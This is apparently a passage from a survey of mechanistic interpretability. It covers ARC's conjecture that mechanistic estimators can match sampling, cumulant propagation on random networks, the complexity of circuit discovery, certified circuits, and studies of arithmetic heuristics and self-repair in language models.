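The presumption of independence causes an error in the second row, and the covariance corrects it. Tracking every cumulant would take too much computation in a large network, because a layer of $n$ neurons has about $n^2$ second-order cumulants and $n^3$ third-order ones. The method therefore tracks cumulants only up to some order $K$.

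### The conjecture that estimates can match sampling

Random sampling is a natural standard for this method. With $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples, its expected squared error is $\varepsilon^2$ times the variance of the output. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) conjectures the matching sampling principle, which states that a mechanistic estimator can always do at least as well in about the same time.

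In detail, the conjecture is that every architecture $M$ has an estimator $G$, and every setting $\theta$ of its weights has an explanation $\pi$ whose length is at most proportional to that of $\theta$, such that three conditions hold for every $\varepsilon$. The estimator takes at most on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ times as long as one run of the network, it is mechanistic, and its error satisfies

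$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(G(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon)-\mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big] \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big].$$

Here $x$ is the part of the input to average over, and $c$ is a randomly chosen context given to the estimator. Without a context, the explanation could just be the answer. A context of 100 bits has $2^{100}$ values, so no explanation of the permitted length could list the answers for all of them.

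Matching sampling is harder than it may seem, because the conjecture covers every possible setting of the weights, including those with no useful structure. ARC expects an estimator that never does worse than sampling to do much better on trained networks, which have a lot of structure, but this is a hope that doesn't follow from the conjecture.

ARC cares about the comparison because sampling is very inefficient for rare events. If an event has probability $p$, then $N$ samples estimate $p$ with a relative error of about $1/\sqrt{Np}$. For a one-in-a-million event, a relative error of 10% requires $Np=100$, or 100 million samples. With one million samples, there is a 37% chance of never seeing the event. A powerful AI system might do something catastrophic even more rarely, and developers would want to know the probability before it happened.

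Knowing the structure can greatly reduce the number of samples needed to estimate a small probability. In ARC's example, a catastrophe requires three conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Someone who knows the conditions are independent can estimate their probabilities separately, using a few million samples in total, and multiply the results to get $10^{-18}$. Sampling the catastrophe directly would take about $10^{18}$ samples.

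An explanation that exists but can't be found would be of little use, so ARC has a second version of the conjecture. It requires a procedure that builds the explanation while the network trains, using an amount of compute comparable to training. ARC believes the procedure may need to observe training, because finished weights could in principle be scrambled so that an efficient analysis could reveal only what the network outputs.

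The summary of a talk on *Low probability estimation* presents the matching sampling principle as a potential formal definition of mechanistic interpretability. The principle is not yet fully formal, because one of its conditions uses the word "mechanistic" without defining it.

### Wide random networks

ARC achieved its main concrete result in May 2026, for untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) study multilayer perceptrons with $n$ neurons in every layer and random Gaussian weights. Their estimator takes the weights of one such network and estimates its average output on Gaussian inputs.

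The simplest form of cumulant propagation isn't accurate enough for this. It computes the covariance of two activations as a series in powers of the covariance of their preactivations. For two different neurons in a random network of large width $n$, that covariance is typically about $1/\sqrt{n}$. At width 256, its first three powers are about 1/16, 1/256 and 1/4096, so it is safe to drop the later terms. But a neuron's covariance with itself doesn't shrink as $n$ grows, so dropping them there leaves an error that remains however wide the network is.

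Wu, Lecomte and colleagues therefore separate out the terms in which the same neuron appears more than once. When $K$ is odd, they also track one number that summarises the next order. With these changes, the squared error fell in proportion to $1/n^K$ in sufficiently wide networks, whereas without them it stopped falling as the networks got wider.

Their main theorem concerns networks with a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions. To reach a mean squared error of order $\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon^2$ is at most of order $1/n^2$, the two methods need

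$$\text{sampling: } O\!\left(\frac{n^2}{\varepsilon^2}\right) \text{ operations}, \qquad \text{cumulant propagation: } O\!\left(\frac{n}{\varepsilon^2}\right) \text{ operations}.$$

The advantage therefore grows in proportion to the width. The theorem bounds the average error over random weights, so it doesn't guarantee a good estimate for every network.

ReLU is not a polynomial, so the theorem doesn't cover it, but the experiments used it successfully. At width 256, the best versions of the algorithm compared with sampling as follows:

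| Hidden layers | Performance for the same number of operations |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 1,000 times better than sampling |
| 4 | about 10 to 100 times better |
| 8 | worse than sampling once $K$ reaches 4 |

Depth is a weakness. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues conjecture that the squared error, relative to the variance of the output, is at most a constant times $(L/n)^K$ for $L$ hidden layers, so deeper networks need to be wider to keep the same bound. They don't know whether any mechanistic method can match sampling as the depth grows without limit. Operation counts also make the current program look faster than it is, because it spends most of its running time on steps that account for a small fraction of the operations. The researchers expect a better implementation to fix this.

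The experiment on rare events is more impressive. It replaced the last activation function with one that outputs 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is a probability. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples, the estimator had a relative error below 30% for probabilities of around two in a million. Matching that accuracy by sampling would take roughly six million samples. In these networks, at least, the weights contain usable information about events that a sample of ordinary size would almost certainly miss.

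They also used the estimate to train a student network of width 8 to imitate a random teacher network of width 16, by gradient descent on the estimated error and without any sampled inputs. The student learned, but slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training, possibly because the estimator is only known to be accurate for random networks and the student's weights stop being random as it learns.

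### From random weights to trained ones

The same difficulty makes it hard to extend this result to networks that people use. In a random network, the low-order cumulants contain most of the information, so the estimator can ignore the others. Training can produce weights for which the high-order cumulants are the largest, and ignoring them then makes the estimate very inaccurate.

According to *Competing with sampling*, the explanation $\pi$ might as well be empty for random weights, because there is no learned structure to point out. The May 2026 result therefore supports the idea of estimating without samples, but it doesn't test whether explanations can improve the estimates.

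In 2025, ARC reported substantial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, in which only the second layer of weights is trained. The explanation consists of large tables of coefficients for a polynomial that approximates the network. ARC believed it could learn these tables during training, but it still needed an efficient way to add up the infinite series that turns them into an estimate. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, written later, says that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem that requires identifying and using learned structure. It adds that continued failure to do so would be "a huge red flag".

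Other work has mostly extended the random case. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* covers problems such as estimating how likely a random assignment is to satisfy a random logical formula. Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* announces at least $100,000 in prizes for better algorithms for random perceptrons. AIcrowd, which runs the contest, describes methods for trained networks as the ultimate goal and "remarkably hard". According to Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, Fischer and colleagues had earlier, in 2022, trained small models on tasks such as recognising handwritten digits by propagating averages and covariances. This shows that the method can be useful beyond random weights, but not that it can match sampling there.

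Real inputs are a further obstacle, because nobody can write down the distribution of questions that people ask a chatbot. ARC would allow sampling to learn about the inputs, but not about the network. It reasons that training may have selected weights that look good to the developers, whereas nothing has optimised the inputs to deceive them.

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano, now the organisation's executive director, divides the programme into two bets. The first, which he considers very likely to be true, is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. The second, which he considers less than 50% likely, is that finding an explanation isn't much harder than finding the phenomenon, so that gradient descent could find explanations for what it has learned. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete.

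### Explanations that nobody can read

ARC doesn't expect people to read the explanations it is looking for. *Competing with sampling* says that an explanation could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible. But a verbatim copy of the network, which passes every test of agreement, would be useless here because the estimator already has the weights. An explanation is worth adding only if it makes the estimate more accurate for the same amount of computation.

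A false explanation can make an estimate badly wrong without any warning, but it can only make a proved bound less useful, not untrue. ARC doesn't require the estimator to check the explanation. It argues that this is acceptable when the explanation is built during training, because the conjecture would then guarantee accuracy on average over training runs. An average guarantee is valuable, but it doesn't show that the estimate is right for the particular network a company is about to release.

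Whether such an object counts as an explanation depends on what people want it for. A reliable estimate of how often a network fails would meet Sharkey and colleagues' practical definition of understanding, if knowledge that only a computer can use counts. For rare failures, the estimate could be more valuable than a readable account that leaves out the unusual cases.

But an estimate doesn't tell a person how the network works. In the extended difference network, the last neuron computes how far the distance between $a$ and $b$ exceeds 1. Someone who knows this can predict the neuron's activation on any input and say what would happen if $g_2$ were switched off. Cumulant propagation estimated the neuron's average activation to within 0.001 without showing how to do either. ARC's advice seems to count as an explanation when it identifies structure that the default estimate missed, but it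 is meant for an algorithm rather than a person. People can read the account of how a transformer finds the largest of four numbers, and a verifier can also use it to prove a bound.

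## The computational cost of finding an explanation

Finding an explanation may take far more computation than checking it. The simplest way to find a circuit is to try every subset of a network's components. With 40 components there are $2^{40}$ subsets, or about 1.1 trillion. A computer that tests a million subsets per second would finish in 13 days, but with 60 components it would need about 36,500 years. When Méloux and colleagues counted explanations across many small networks, they had to skip every circuit that kept 70% or more of the components.

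A cleverer search might avoid most of this work. Complexity theory, which studies how the computing time for a problem grows with the problem's size, can show when such a search is unlikely to exist.

### Classes of difficulty

A problem is in the class P if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. A yes-or-no problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. For example, the question of whether some small circuit gives the network's answer on a given input is in NP, because a computer can check a proposed circuit by running it.

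Checking is harder if the circuit has to agree with the network on every input, since 100 binary inputs have $2^{100}$ combinations. Finding such a circuit involves searching over circuits and, for each one, searching for an input on which it disagrees with the network. Deciding whether such a circuit exists is a problem in $\Sigma_2^p$, the next level above NP in the polynomial hierarchy.

| Class | Typical question about a network |
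|---|---|
| P | What is the output on this input? |
| NP | Does some circuit of at most $u$ neurons give the same output on this input? |
| coNP | Does this circuit agree with the network on every input? |
| $\Sigma_2^p$ | Does some circuit of at most $u$ neurons agree with the network on every input? |
| #P | How many circuits of at most $u$ neurons give the same output on this input? |

A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. The other classes have hard and complete problems in a similar sense. Most theorists believe that NP-hard problems have no polynomial-time algorithms, but nobody has proved it, so every hardness result below depends on that assumption or a similar one.

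Some NP-complete problems can be solved quickly when a particular parameter is small. Suppose we want $k$ vertices of a graph that together touch every edge (a vertex cover). At least one end of each edge must be in the cover, so we can repeatedly pick an untouched edge and try adding each of its ends. This gives at most $2^k$ cases, so the running time is about $2^k$ times the size of the graph. For $k=10$, that is about a thousand times the size of the graph. Such a problem is called fixed-parameter tractable, because the exponential part of the running time depends only on $k$.

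Finding a clique, a set of $k$ vertices that are all joined to each other, seems to have no such shortcut. A graph with 1,000 vertices has about $2.6\times10^{23}$ groups of 10 to check. Clique is complete for the class W[1], and theorists believe that W[1]-hard problems aren't fixed-parameter tractable.

### Explaining decisions by their inputs

People often say that a decision tree is more interpretable than a neural network. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, turn this into a claim that can be proved. They choose a question someone might ask about a model's decision, and call one kind of model strictly more interpretable than another for that question if answering it for the first kind belongs to an easier complexity class.

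They compared decision trees, multilayer perceptrons and perceptrons. A perceptron is a single neuron that outputs 1 if a weighted sum of its inputs reaches a threshold, which makes it a linear model. The inputs to all three models are 0 or 1.

| Question | Decision trees | Perceptrons | Multilayer perceptrons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most $k$ inputs change the answer? | P | P | NP-complete |
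| Do some $k$ or fewer of the input values guarantee the answer? | NP-complete | P | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| Do these particular input values guarantee the answer? | P | P | coNP-complete |
| With some inputs fixed, how many settings of the rest give the answer 1? | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Consider a perceptron that accepts an application if $3a+2b+c \ge 3$, and an applicant with all three inputs equal to 1. To find the fewest changes that lead to a rejection, we can start with the input that supports the decision most. Changing $a$ lowers the sum from 6 to 3, which is still enough for acceptance. Changing $b$ as well lowers it to 1, so two changes are needed. The same ranking shows that $a=1$ alone guarantees acceptance. Sorting the inputs works for any perceptron, because each input contributes separately to the sum. In a multilayer perceptron, the effect of one input can depend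 on the others.

The results support the common belief that linear models and trees are more interpretable than neural networks, although counting exactly is as hard for perceptrons as for multilayer ones. A fast algorithm can approximate the count for perceptrons, but probably not for multilayer ones. Perceptrons are easier to interpret than trees for some questions and harder for others.

Barceló and colleagues also found some support for the belief that shallow networks are more interpretable than deep ones. Under a further assumption and with limited weight precision, finding a small change that alters the answer is easier for networks with 6 layers than for networks with 36. The proof requires a large gap in depth, so it doesn't show that the problem is easier for 6 layers than for 7.

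They don't claim that this is the right definition of interpretability. A computer may easily answer these questions about a perceptron with a million weights, while a person may still understand little about it. The questions also concern only the function from inputs to outputs, so their answers are the same for the counting and difference networks for XOR.

### Searching for circuits

In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) ask similar questions about a network's internal parts. They study multilayer perceptrons and treat a circuit as a set of neurons. Each question has a local version, for one or more given inputs, and a global version, for all possible inputs.

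- A **sufficient** circuit gives the network's output when all other neurons are removed.
- A sufficient circuit is **minimal** if no smaller part of it is sufficient. It need not be the smallest sufficient circuit in the network.
- The **ablation** question asks for a small set of neurons whose removal changes the output. **Clamping** sets the neurons to a fixed value instead.
- The **patching** question asks for a small set of neurons that can transfer an answer. If they take their activations from one input, the network must give that input's answer on all the other given inputs.
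- A **necessary** set shares at least one neuron with every sufficient circuit.
- The **robustness** question asks whether the output survives the removal of any $k$ neurons from a chosen group.

In the counting network for XOR, $h_1$ alone gives the right answer on (0,1), so it is a minimal sufficient circuit for that input. But on (1,1) it gives 2 instead of 0. The only circuit that is sufficient on all four inputs contains both hidden neurons.

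| Question | Given inputs | All inputs | Finding the smallest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient circuit of limited size | NP-complete | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete | hard to approximate |
| Minimal sufficient circuit of limited size | NP-complete | NP-hard | open |
| Ablation, clamping or patching | NP-complete | NP-hard | hard to approximate |
| Necessary set | NP-hard | NP-hard | hard to approximate |
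| Robustness | coNP-complete | coNP-hard | open |
| Robustness, small group of neurons | fixed-parameter tractable | fixed-parameter tractable if there are also few inputs | – |
| Quasi-minimal sufficient or patched circuit | P | open | – |
| Neurons that respond to one set of inputs and not to another | P | open | – |

A reduction from the clique problem shows why finding a small sufficient circuit is hard. For example, a graph with vertices A, B, C and D and edges AB, AC, BC and CD can be turned into a network with one input neuron, a neuron for each vertex, a neuron for each edge, and one output neuron. When the input is 1, every vertex neuron is active. An edge neuron is active only if the neurons for both its endpoints are active, and the output is 1 only if at least three edge neurons are active.

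This network has ten neurons and outputs 1. It has a sufficient circuit of at most eight neurons only if the graph contains a triangle. The input, the output and three edge neurons take up five of the eight places, which leaves three for vertices, and three edges have only three endpoints in total if they form a triangle. A, B and C form one, so their circuit is small enough. For a clique of $k$ vertices, the same construction sets the size limit at $k(k-1)/2+k+2$ neurons. A fast method for finding small circuits would therefore also find cliques quickly.

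The construction always has four layers, so the problem is hard even for shallow networks. Looking only for very small circuits doesn't help either, because circuit size depends only on $k$, and clique is W[1]-hard when $k$ is the parameter.

### What makes the search easier

Adolfi and colleagues make the search tractable by asking for a quasi-minimal circuit, which is a sufficient circuit with at least one known neuron whose removal breaks it. The procedure for a given input takes only a few runs:

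1. Put the neurons in any order. With none removed, the network gives the right answer. With all removed, it doesn't.
2. Remove the first half and run what is left.
3. If the answer is still right, try removing more of the list. If it is wrong, try removing fewer.
4. Keep halving the gap until removing one more neuron makes the difference between right and wrong.

For 1,000 neurons, this takes about ten runs, but it doesn't guarantee that the other neurons in the circuit matter. In the XOR example, $h_1$ and $h_2$ together are quasi-minimal for (0,1) because removing $h_1$ breaks the circuit, even though $h_2$ contributes nothing on that input. In a large network, the procedure could return nearly every neuron. Ordering the neurons sensibly, for example by gradients, makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

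ACDC removes connections one at a time and runs in polynomial time. Adolfi and colleagues therefore argue that it is unlikely to solve the hard problems in general but is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. This would explain why the circuits it finds can look good and still include parts that aren't needed.

Robustness becomes tractable if the question concerns only a small group of neurons. A group of 20 has about a million subsets, which a computer can test one by one. Researchers can also translate the NP-complete questions into satisfiability problems, which existing solvers often handle well in practice. This translation isn't available for sufficient circuits on all inputs, because that problem is harder than NP under the usual assumptions.

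### What hardness doesn't show

These theorems rule out a fast algorithm that works on every network. The networks in the proofs encode graph puzzles, and training may produce networks that are easier to search. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the evidence so far is against it, since existing heuristics often find circuits that are unfaithful or larger than necessary. I find that evidence weak because a poor heuristic can fail on an easy problem. Such failures can also come from the choice of ablation or test inputs, as discussed in earlier sections.

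Redundancy could make trained networks easier to search. If many circuits produce the same behaviour, a heuristic is more likely to find one of them. But the researcher must then choose among rival explanations, which makes interpretation harder.

The hardness of approximation is also narrow in scope. It rules out a polynomial-time method that always gets within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest circuit, or one that can get within any chosen percentage of its size, however small. But it doesn't rule out a polynomial-time method that always finds a circuit at most twice as large as the smallest, which would be good enough for many purposes.

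Researchers can also choose a different problem. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents CircuitLasso, which predicts each component's activation as a weighted sum of earlier components' activations. A penalty pushes most of the weights to zero, and the remaining connections form the circuit. On networks from InterpBench, CircuitLasso's circuits matched the known ones about as well as those of a leading gradient-based method, and took much less time to find. The paper also reports experiments on language models with up to 9 billion parameters.

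CircuitLasso is fast because it does not test whether the circuit is sufficient. It uses recorded activations without intervening, so two components that respond to the same earlier signal may look connected even if neither affects the other. Yin and colleagues describe the result as a map of dependencies and acknowledge that it is not guaranteed to be faithful. The map can suggest circuits, but they still need to be tested.

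### Circuits with certificates

Most tests run a circuit on a sample of inputs, and a slightly different input might break it. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, search for circuits that provably agree with the network across a continuous region. If $f_G$ is the network, $f_C$ the circuit and $\mathcal{Z}$ the set of all inputs within a small distance of some chosen images, the requirement is

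$$\|f_C(z)-f_G(z)\| \le \delta \quad\text{for every } z \in \mathcal{Z}.$$

Here $\delta$ is the largest difference in output that the user will accept. To check the condition, Hadad and colleagues place a copy of the circuit beside the network and feed both the same input. They give this combined network to α,β-CROWN, a program that proves upper and lower bounds on a neural network's output over a whole region. It divides the region when the bounds are too loose.

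A second certificate covers patching. The circuit's output must stay within $\delta$ of the network's on the chosen images, even when the neurons outside the circuit take any activations that inputs from a region can produce. Researchers therefore don't have to decide whether zeros or averages are the right replacement.

Hadad and colleagues tested both on image classifiers that researchers commonly use to evaluate verifiers. The units were neurons for handwritten digits (MNIST) and convolutional filters for the rest. The table gives the results for input regions, where robustness is the share of circuits that stayed within the tolerance throughout the region.

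| Images | Size from sampling | Robustness from sampling | Certified size | Time to find a certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Runways (TaxiNet) | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

Sampling took less than a second but produced circuits that usually failed somewhere in the region. The certified circuits were all robust and on average needed at most about three more units. The patching results were similar. Circuits found by replacing the other units with zeros or averages were robust in 33% to 63% of cases, and certified circuits of about the same size took 3 to 90 minutes.

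The networks in the table are far smaller than a language model. According to Hadad and colleagues, verifiers can now handle moderately large image networks, but transformers remain a major challenge. The certificates cover only small regions around chosen images. Unlike a compact proof, which concerns a network's accuracy, a certificate concerns whether part of a network agrees with the whole, so someone still has to work out what that part computes.

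### How small is minimal?

Hadad and colleagues distinguish four meanings of "minimal" with a toy network whose output is the XOR of six components. Its inputs are $x_1$ and $x_2$, and $\oplus$ stands for XOR. The components are

$$v_1=x_2,\quad v_2=v_3=x_1,\quad v_4=v_5=x_1\oplus x_2,\quad v_6=0.$$

Equal components cancel, so the network's output is simply $x_2$.

| Kind of minimality | Requirement | Example |
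|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | removing some component breaks the circuit | $v_1,v_2,v_3,v_4,v_5$ |
| Locally minimal | removing any one component breaks it | $v_1,v_2,v_3$ |
| Subset-minimal | removing any set of components breaks it | $v_2,v_4$ |
| Cardinally minimal | no smaller circuit works | $v_1$ |

The circuit $v_1,v_2,v_3$ shows why removing components one at a time can mislead. Removing $v_2$ or $v_3$ alone changes the output, but removing both does not.

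This can't happen if the test is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a faithful circuit never breaks it. In that case, a single pass that removes every component it can gives a subset-minimal circuit. Hadad and colleagues prove that their combined test of inputs and patching is monotonic under two conditions. The patching region must include the input region, and any combination of activations taken from different inputs must be one that some single input could produce. The second condition is very demanding because each layer computes its activations from those of the layer before, so a first layer taken from one image and a second layer taken from another will rarely match any image. Without this condition, the certificates of agreement still hold, but the circuit is no longer guaranteed to be minimal.

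Monotonicity also gives a way to prove that a circuit is the smallest possible. Suppose that removing $a$ breaks the network, and so does removing $b$ and $c$ together. Every faithful circuit must then contain $a$ and at least one of $b$ and $c$, so none can have fewer than two components. Hadad and colleagues collected sets of up to three components whose removal breaks the network, then used the RC2 solver to find the smallest selection that includes at least one component from each set. In some runs, the circuit they had already found was this size, so no smaller faithful circuit exists under the same conditions.

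*Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) shows that what counts as a minimal set of inputs for a fixed system also depends on which combinations of input values are possible. For example, one classifier reads a handwritten digit as 16 blocks with four possible values each. Eleven of the blocks are enough to recover every prediction on 510 held-out inputs, but 15 are necessary across all $4^{16}$ (about 4.3 billion) combinations. The classifier is structured as a decision tree, so one can prove this by comparing its branches instead of trying every combination. For a system given as a general logical circuit, deciding whether even one input is unnecessary is coNP-complete.

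Simas proves that if every combination of input values can occur, there is exactly one smallest set of inputs to keep. If some combinations never occur, there can be several, and choosing a small enough set is $\Sigma_2^p$-complete. In the simplest case, two inputs always agree, so either can replace the other.

The components inside a network are usually in this second situation, because they all depend on the same inputs. If the six components of the toy network could vary independently, its output would depend on all six. But only four combinations occur, and in all four $v_1$ equals $v_2\oplus v_4$, so either $v_1$ alone or the pair $v_2,v_4$ is enough to determine the output.

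## How trained networks depart from the formal models

A faster search for explanations helps only if the trained network contains a short algorithm that people can read. Causal abstraction compares a network with a proposed algorithm, decompilation looks for a short program, and description length favors short explanations, but none of these guarantees that the network contains such an algorithm. The XOR networks and the small network for hierarchical equality did because someone put it there.

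### Explanatory optimism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi turn this assumption into a conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In the strong version, people can understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligence that has implicit explanatory knowledge and belongs to some "explanatory complexity class". In the weak version, they can understand most of it. In both, people have plenty of time, good explanations and tools such as external memory.

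A network may well use concepts that people don't have yet but could learn, as students learn what a Fourier transform is. The greater threat to interpretability is what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts, which affect the network's behaviour but which nobody could ever translate into human terms. If most of a network's important concepts were alien, they argue, it isn't clear how interpretability research could proceed. They therefore treat the weak version as a precondition for the field. They don't argue that it is true, but invite others to formalise it and then prove or refute it. They think a disproof, or a convincing argument against it, should make researchers reconsider what they work on.

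Experiments that would count against the principle are harder to identify, because nobody has defined the complexity class or a measure of "most", and a person who fails to understand a concept may just need more time. The best available evidence would be a feature that strongly affects a network's outputs in ways skilled people still can't predict after long study. Even that would not count against explanations meant for a computer, such as the advice ARC wants to give its estimators.

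The principle also does not limit how long an explanation can be. A network could use only familiar concepts and still need an explanation too long for anyone to read.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi believe that each network contains an idealised explanation of its own behaviour, which researchers should try to extract. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, doubt that there is one correct way to divide a network into parts. Biologists, for example, study organs, cells and molecules without deciding which is the real mechanism. Williams and colleagues would judge a division by how well it helps researchers understand, predict and intervene on the network. They also suggest that a model's answer often comes from many small routines interacting in complex ways, and the best-known study of arithmetic in language models found something very similar.

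### Arithmetic by many small rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, tested whether language models calculate with a general algorithm or remember answers. They mainly studied Llama 3 8B, on prompts it answered correctly, such as "226 − 68 =". Activation patching pointed to a circuit made up of the MLPs and a few attention heads. The heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where the later MLPs produce the answer. When they replaced everything outside this circuit with average activations, the circuit kept 96% of the model's performance, measured by the score of the right answer. In the later MLPs, 200 neurons per layer (about 1.5%) were enough.

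Many of these neurons follow simple rules. One is highly active when the answer to a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond to remainders, such as whether the first number is even, or to patterns of digits. Nikankin and colleagues call the collection a "bag of heuristics". Here is a simplified version for 226 − 68, in which each of three rules gives one point to every number that fits it.

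| Candidate | Between 150 and 180 | Ends in 8 | Remainder 2 when divided by 3 | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | yes | yes | yes | 3 |
| 168 | yes | yes | no | 2 |
| 178 | yes | yes | no | 2 |
| 152 | yes | no | yes | 2 |
| 188 | no | yes | yes | 2 |

No rule picks out the answer by itself, but 158 is the only number that fits all three.

Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one rule. They then switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time. On prompts to which the rule applied, accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 points, and it generally fell less on other prompts. Switching off neurons from several rules that applied to the same prompt lowered accuracy far more than switching off equally many neurons from rules that didn't apply. Prompts the model got wrong had more matching neurons on average, but those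 neurons gave the right answer slightly less support in total, so the mistakes didn't come from a shortage of rules.

Causal abstraction could accommodate all this with an algorithm that has one variable per rule and a last step that adds up the points. A person could read any line of the algorithm, but it would have thousands of lines for four operations on numbers up to 1,000. The study is therefore evidence against short explanations but not against readable ones, and it does little to weaken explanatory optimism.

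It may also explain why rotations failed to find a carry variable in Llama 3.1 8B. A slightly more flexible map did find something, but it was probably a parasite feature. Llama reads each of these numbers as a single token, so it can apply rules to whole numbers and may never represent a carry. Nikankin and colleagues caution that a model that reads one digit at a time might work differently.

Other researchers describe the same ability in other terms, including geometric representations of numbers and separate pathways for rough size and exact value. Some of these accounts may be compatible. A neuron that responds to answers ending in 8 repeats every ten numbers, so it could be built from the Fourier features that Zhou and colleagues found in models fine-tuned on arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues accept that such features play a part, so the mechanism may look like a bag of heuristics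 only because they described it neuron by neuron. In the networks that compute many ANDs in superposition, individual neurons also detect strange combinations of inputs, but averages over groups of neurons have a simple meaning.

### Components that compensate

Ablation is meant to measure what a component contributes, but other components can compensate for its removal. In experiments on factual recall, *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that removing one attention layer made another increase its own effect. This is surprising because nobody ablates a model in ordinary use, so the ability to compensate looks like a waste of parameters.

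One can measure compensation by comparing an attention head's direct effect on the output with the effect of removing the head. Suppose a head directly adds 2 to the score of the right token. If no other component responded, removing the head would lower the score by 2. If the score falls by only 0.5, other components have made up the remaining 1.5. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) made this comparison on ordinary text, including a million tokens for the one-billion-parameter Pythia model. It removed each head's contribution by replacing the head's activations with activations from other inputs. To avoid measuring noise, it averaged over the 2% of tokens on which each head had the largest direct effect. Across model sizes and families, other components compensated for the removal of many heads in later layers, but only partially.

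Suppose that on some input, component $A$ outputs 2, a backup component computes $B = \mathrm{ReLU}(2-A)$, and the network returns $A+B$.

| Run | $A$ | $B$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| $A$ removed | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| $B$ removed | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Both removed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As with duplicated mechanisms, removing either component alone does not change the output. The explanation "the output is $A$" is therefore correct when the network runs normally but wrong when $A$ is removed.

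This case is consistent with the definition of causal abstraction, because $B$ computes the same function throughout and only its input changes. But the definition requires the algorithm to include $B$, even if $B$ is inactive whenever the network runs normally. The case also violates the common assumption that the damage from removing a component equals its contribution, which methods that prune a network to a small circuit often rely on. *The Hydra Effect* asks whether responsibility belongs to the layer that acts in the intact network or to the parts that compensate. $A$ is enough to predict ordinary outputs, but removing a behaviour by deleting components requires knowing about $B$ as well.

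### Explanations tied to the inputs tested

The prompts in the arithmetic study all had the same form, two numbers and an operator. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, looked for the same neurons when a problem appears in symbols, as a word problem or as Python code. They ranked the neurons of three Llama 3 models separately for each format. The lists for the three formats overlapped most in the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer, and the overlap shrank as less important neurons were added. The formats therefore seem to share a core of important neurons, while less important ones are more specific to a format.

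Naganna and colleagues then took problems that a model solved in one format but failed in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected over 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction. They conclude that the failures come from different activations in a shared circuit, not from separate circuits.

The 97% is weaker evidence for this than it might seem. The experiment copied activations at the last position from layer 16 onwards, and in Llama 3 8B a simple classifier can decode the answer from that position at about this depth. The copy may therefore have transferred a finished answer. That would show that later layers use these neurons in the same way in both formats, but not that the failed run was applying the same rules. The better evidence is that the shared neurons consistently belonged to the same families of rules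 in all three formats.

Other parts of the mechanism don't carry over. Naganna and colleagues report that Mamidanna and colleagues found a small set of attention connections that brings the numbers to the last position in direct arithmetic but fails on word problems and code. An "arithmetic circuit" can therefore consist of parts that work on different ranges of inputs, and testing it only on prompts like "226 − 68 =" wouldn't reveal this.

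A formal result holds only for the chosen inputs, so the choice of prompts matters. Both arithmetic studies identified neurons using only prompts the model answered correctly. This makes sense for finding out how a model succeeds, but it can leave out whatever interferes when the model fails. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also point out that mechanistic explanations concern a model, while people usually deal with a system built around it. For example, an account of how Llama subtracts would not cover a chatbot that passes the problem to a calculator.

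### What the named rules leave out

Of the important neurons, 9% matched no rule, or 288 for each operation. Nikankin and colleagues inspected such neurons by hand and found no clear patterns. The full circuit also left 4% of the performance unaccounted for.

The gap could be larger, because neither percentage measures how much of the computation the rules explain. The 96% describes the circuit before anyone has matched its neurons to rules. For the 91%, a neuron counts as following a rule if its top-activating prompts overlap with the rule's prompts by more than 0.6, so it can still do a fair amount that the rule doesn't describe. A stricter test would replace each neuron's activation with the value its rule predicts and then run the rest of the network, as the replaceability axioms require.

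The researchers defined the rules after looking at activation patterns, so it would also help to know how many unimportant neurons match some rule by chance. The organisers of IPAM's 2026 workshop *Foundations of Interpretability* warn that even an untrained model can produce explanations that look compelling but are uninformative.

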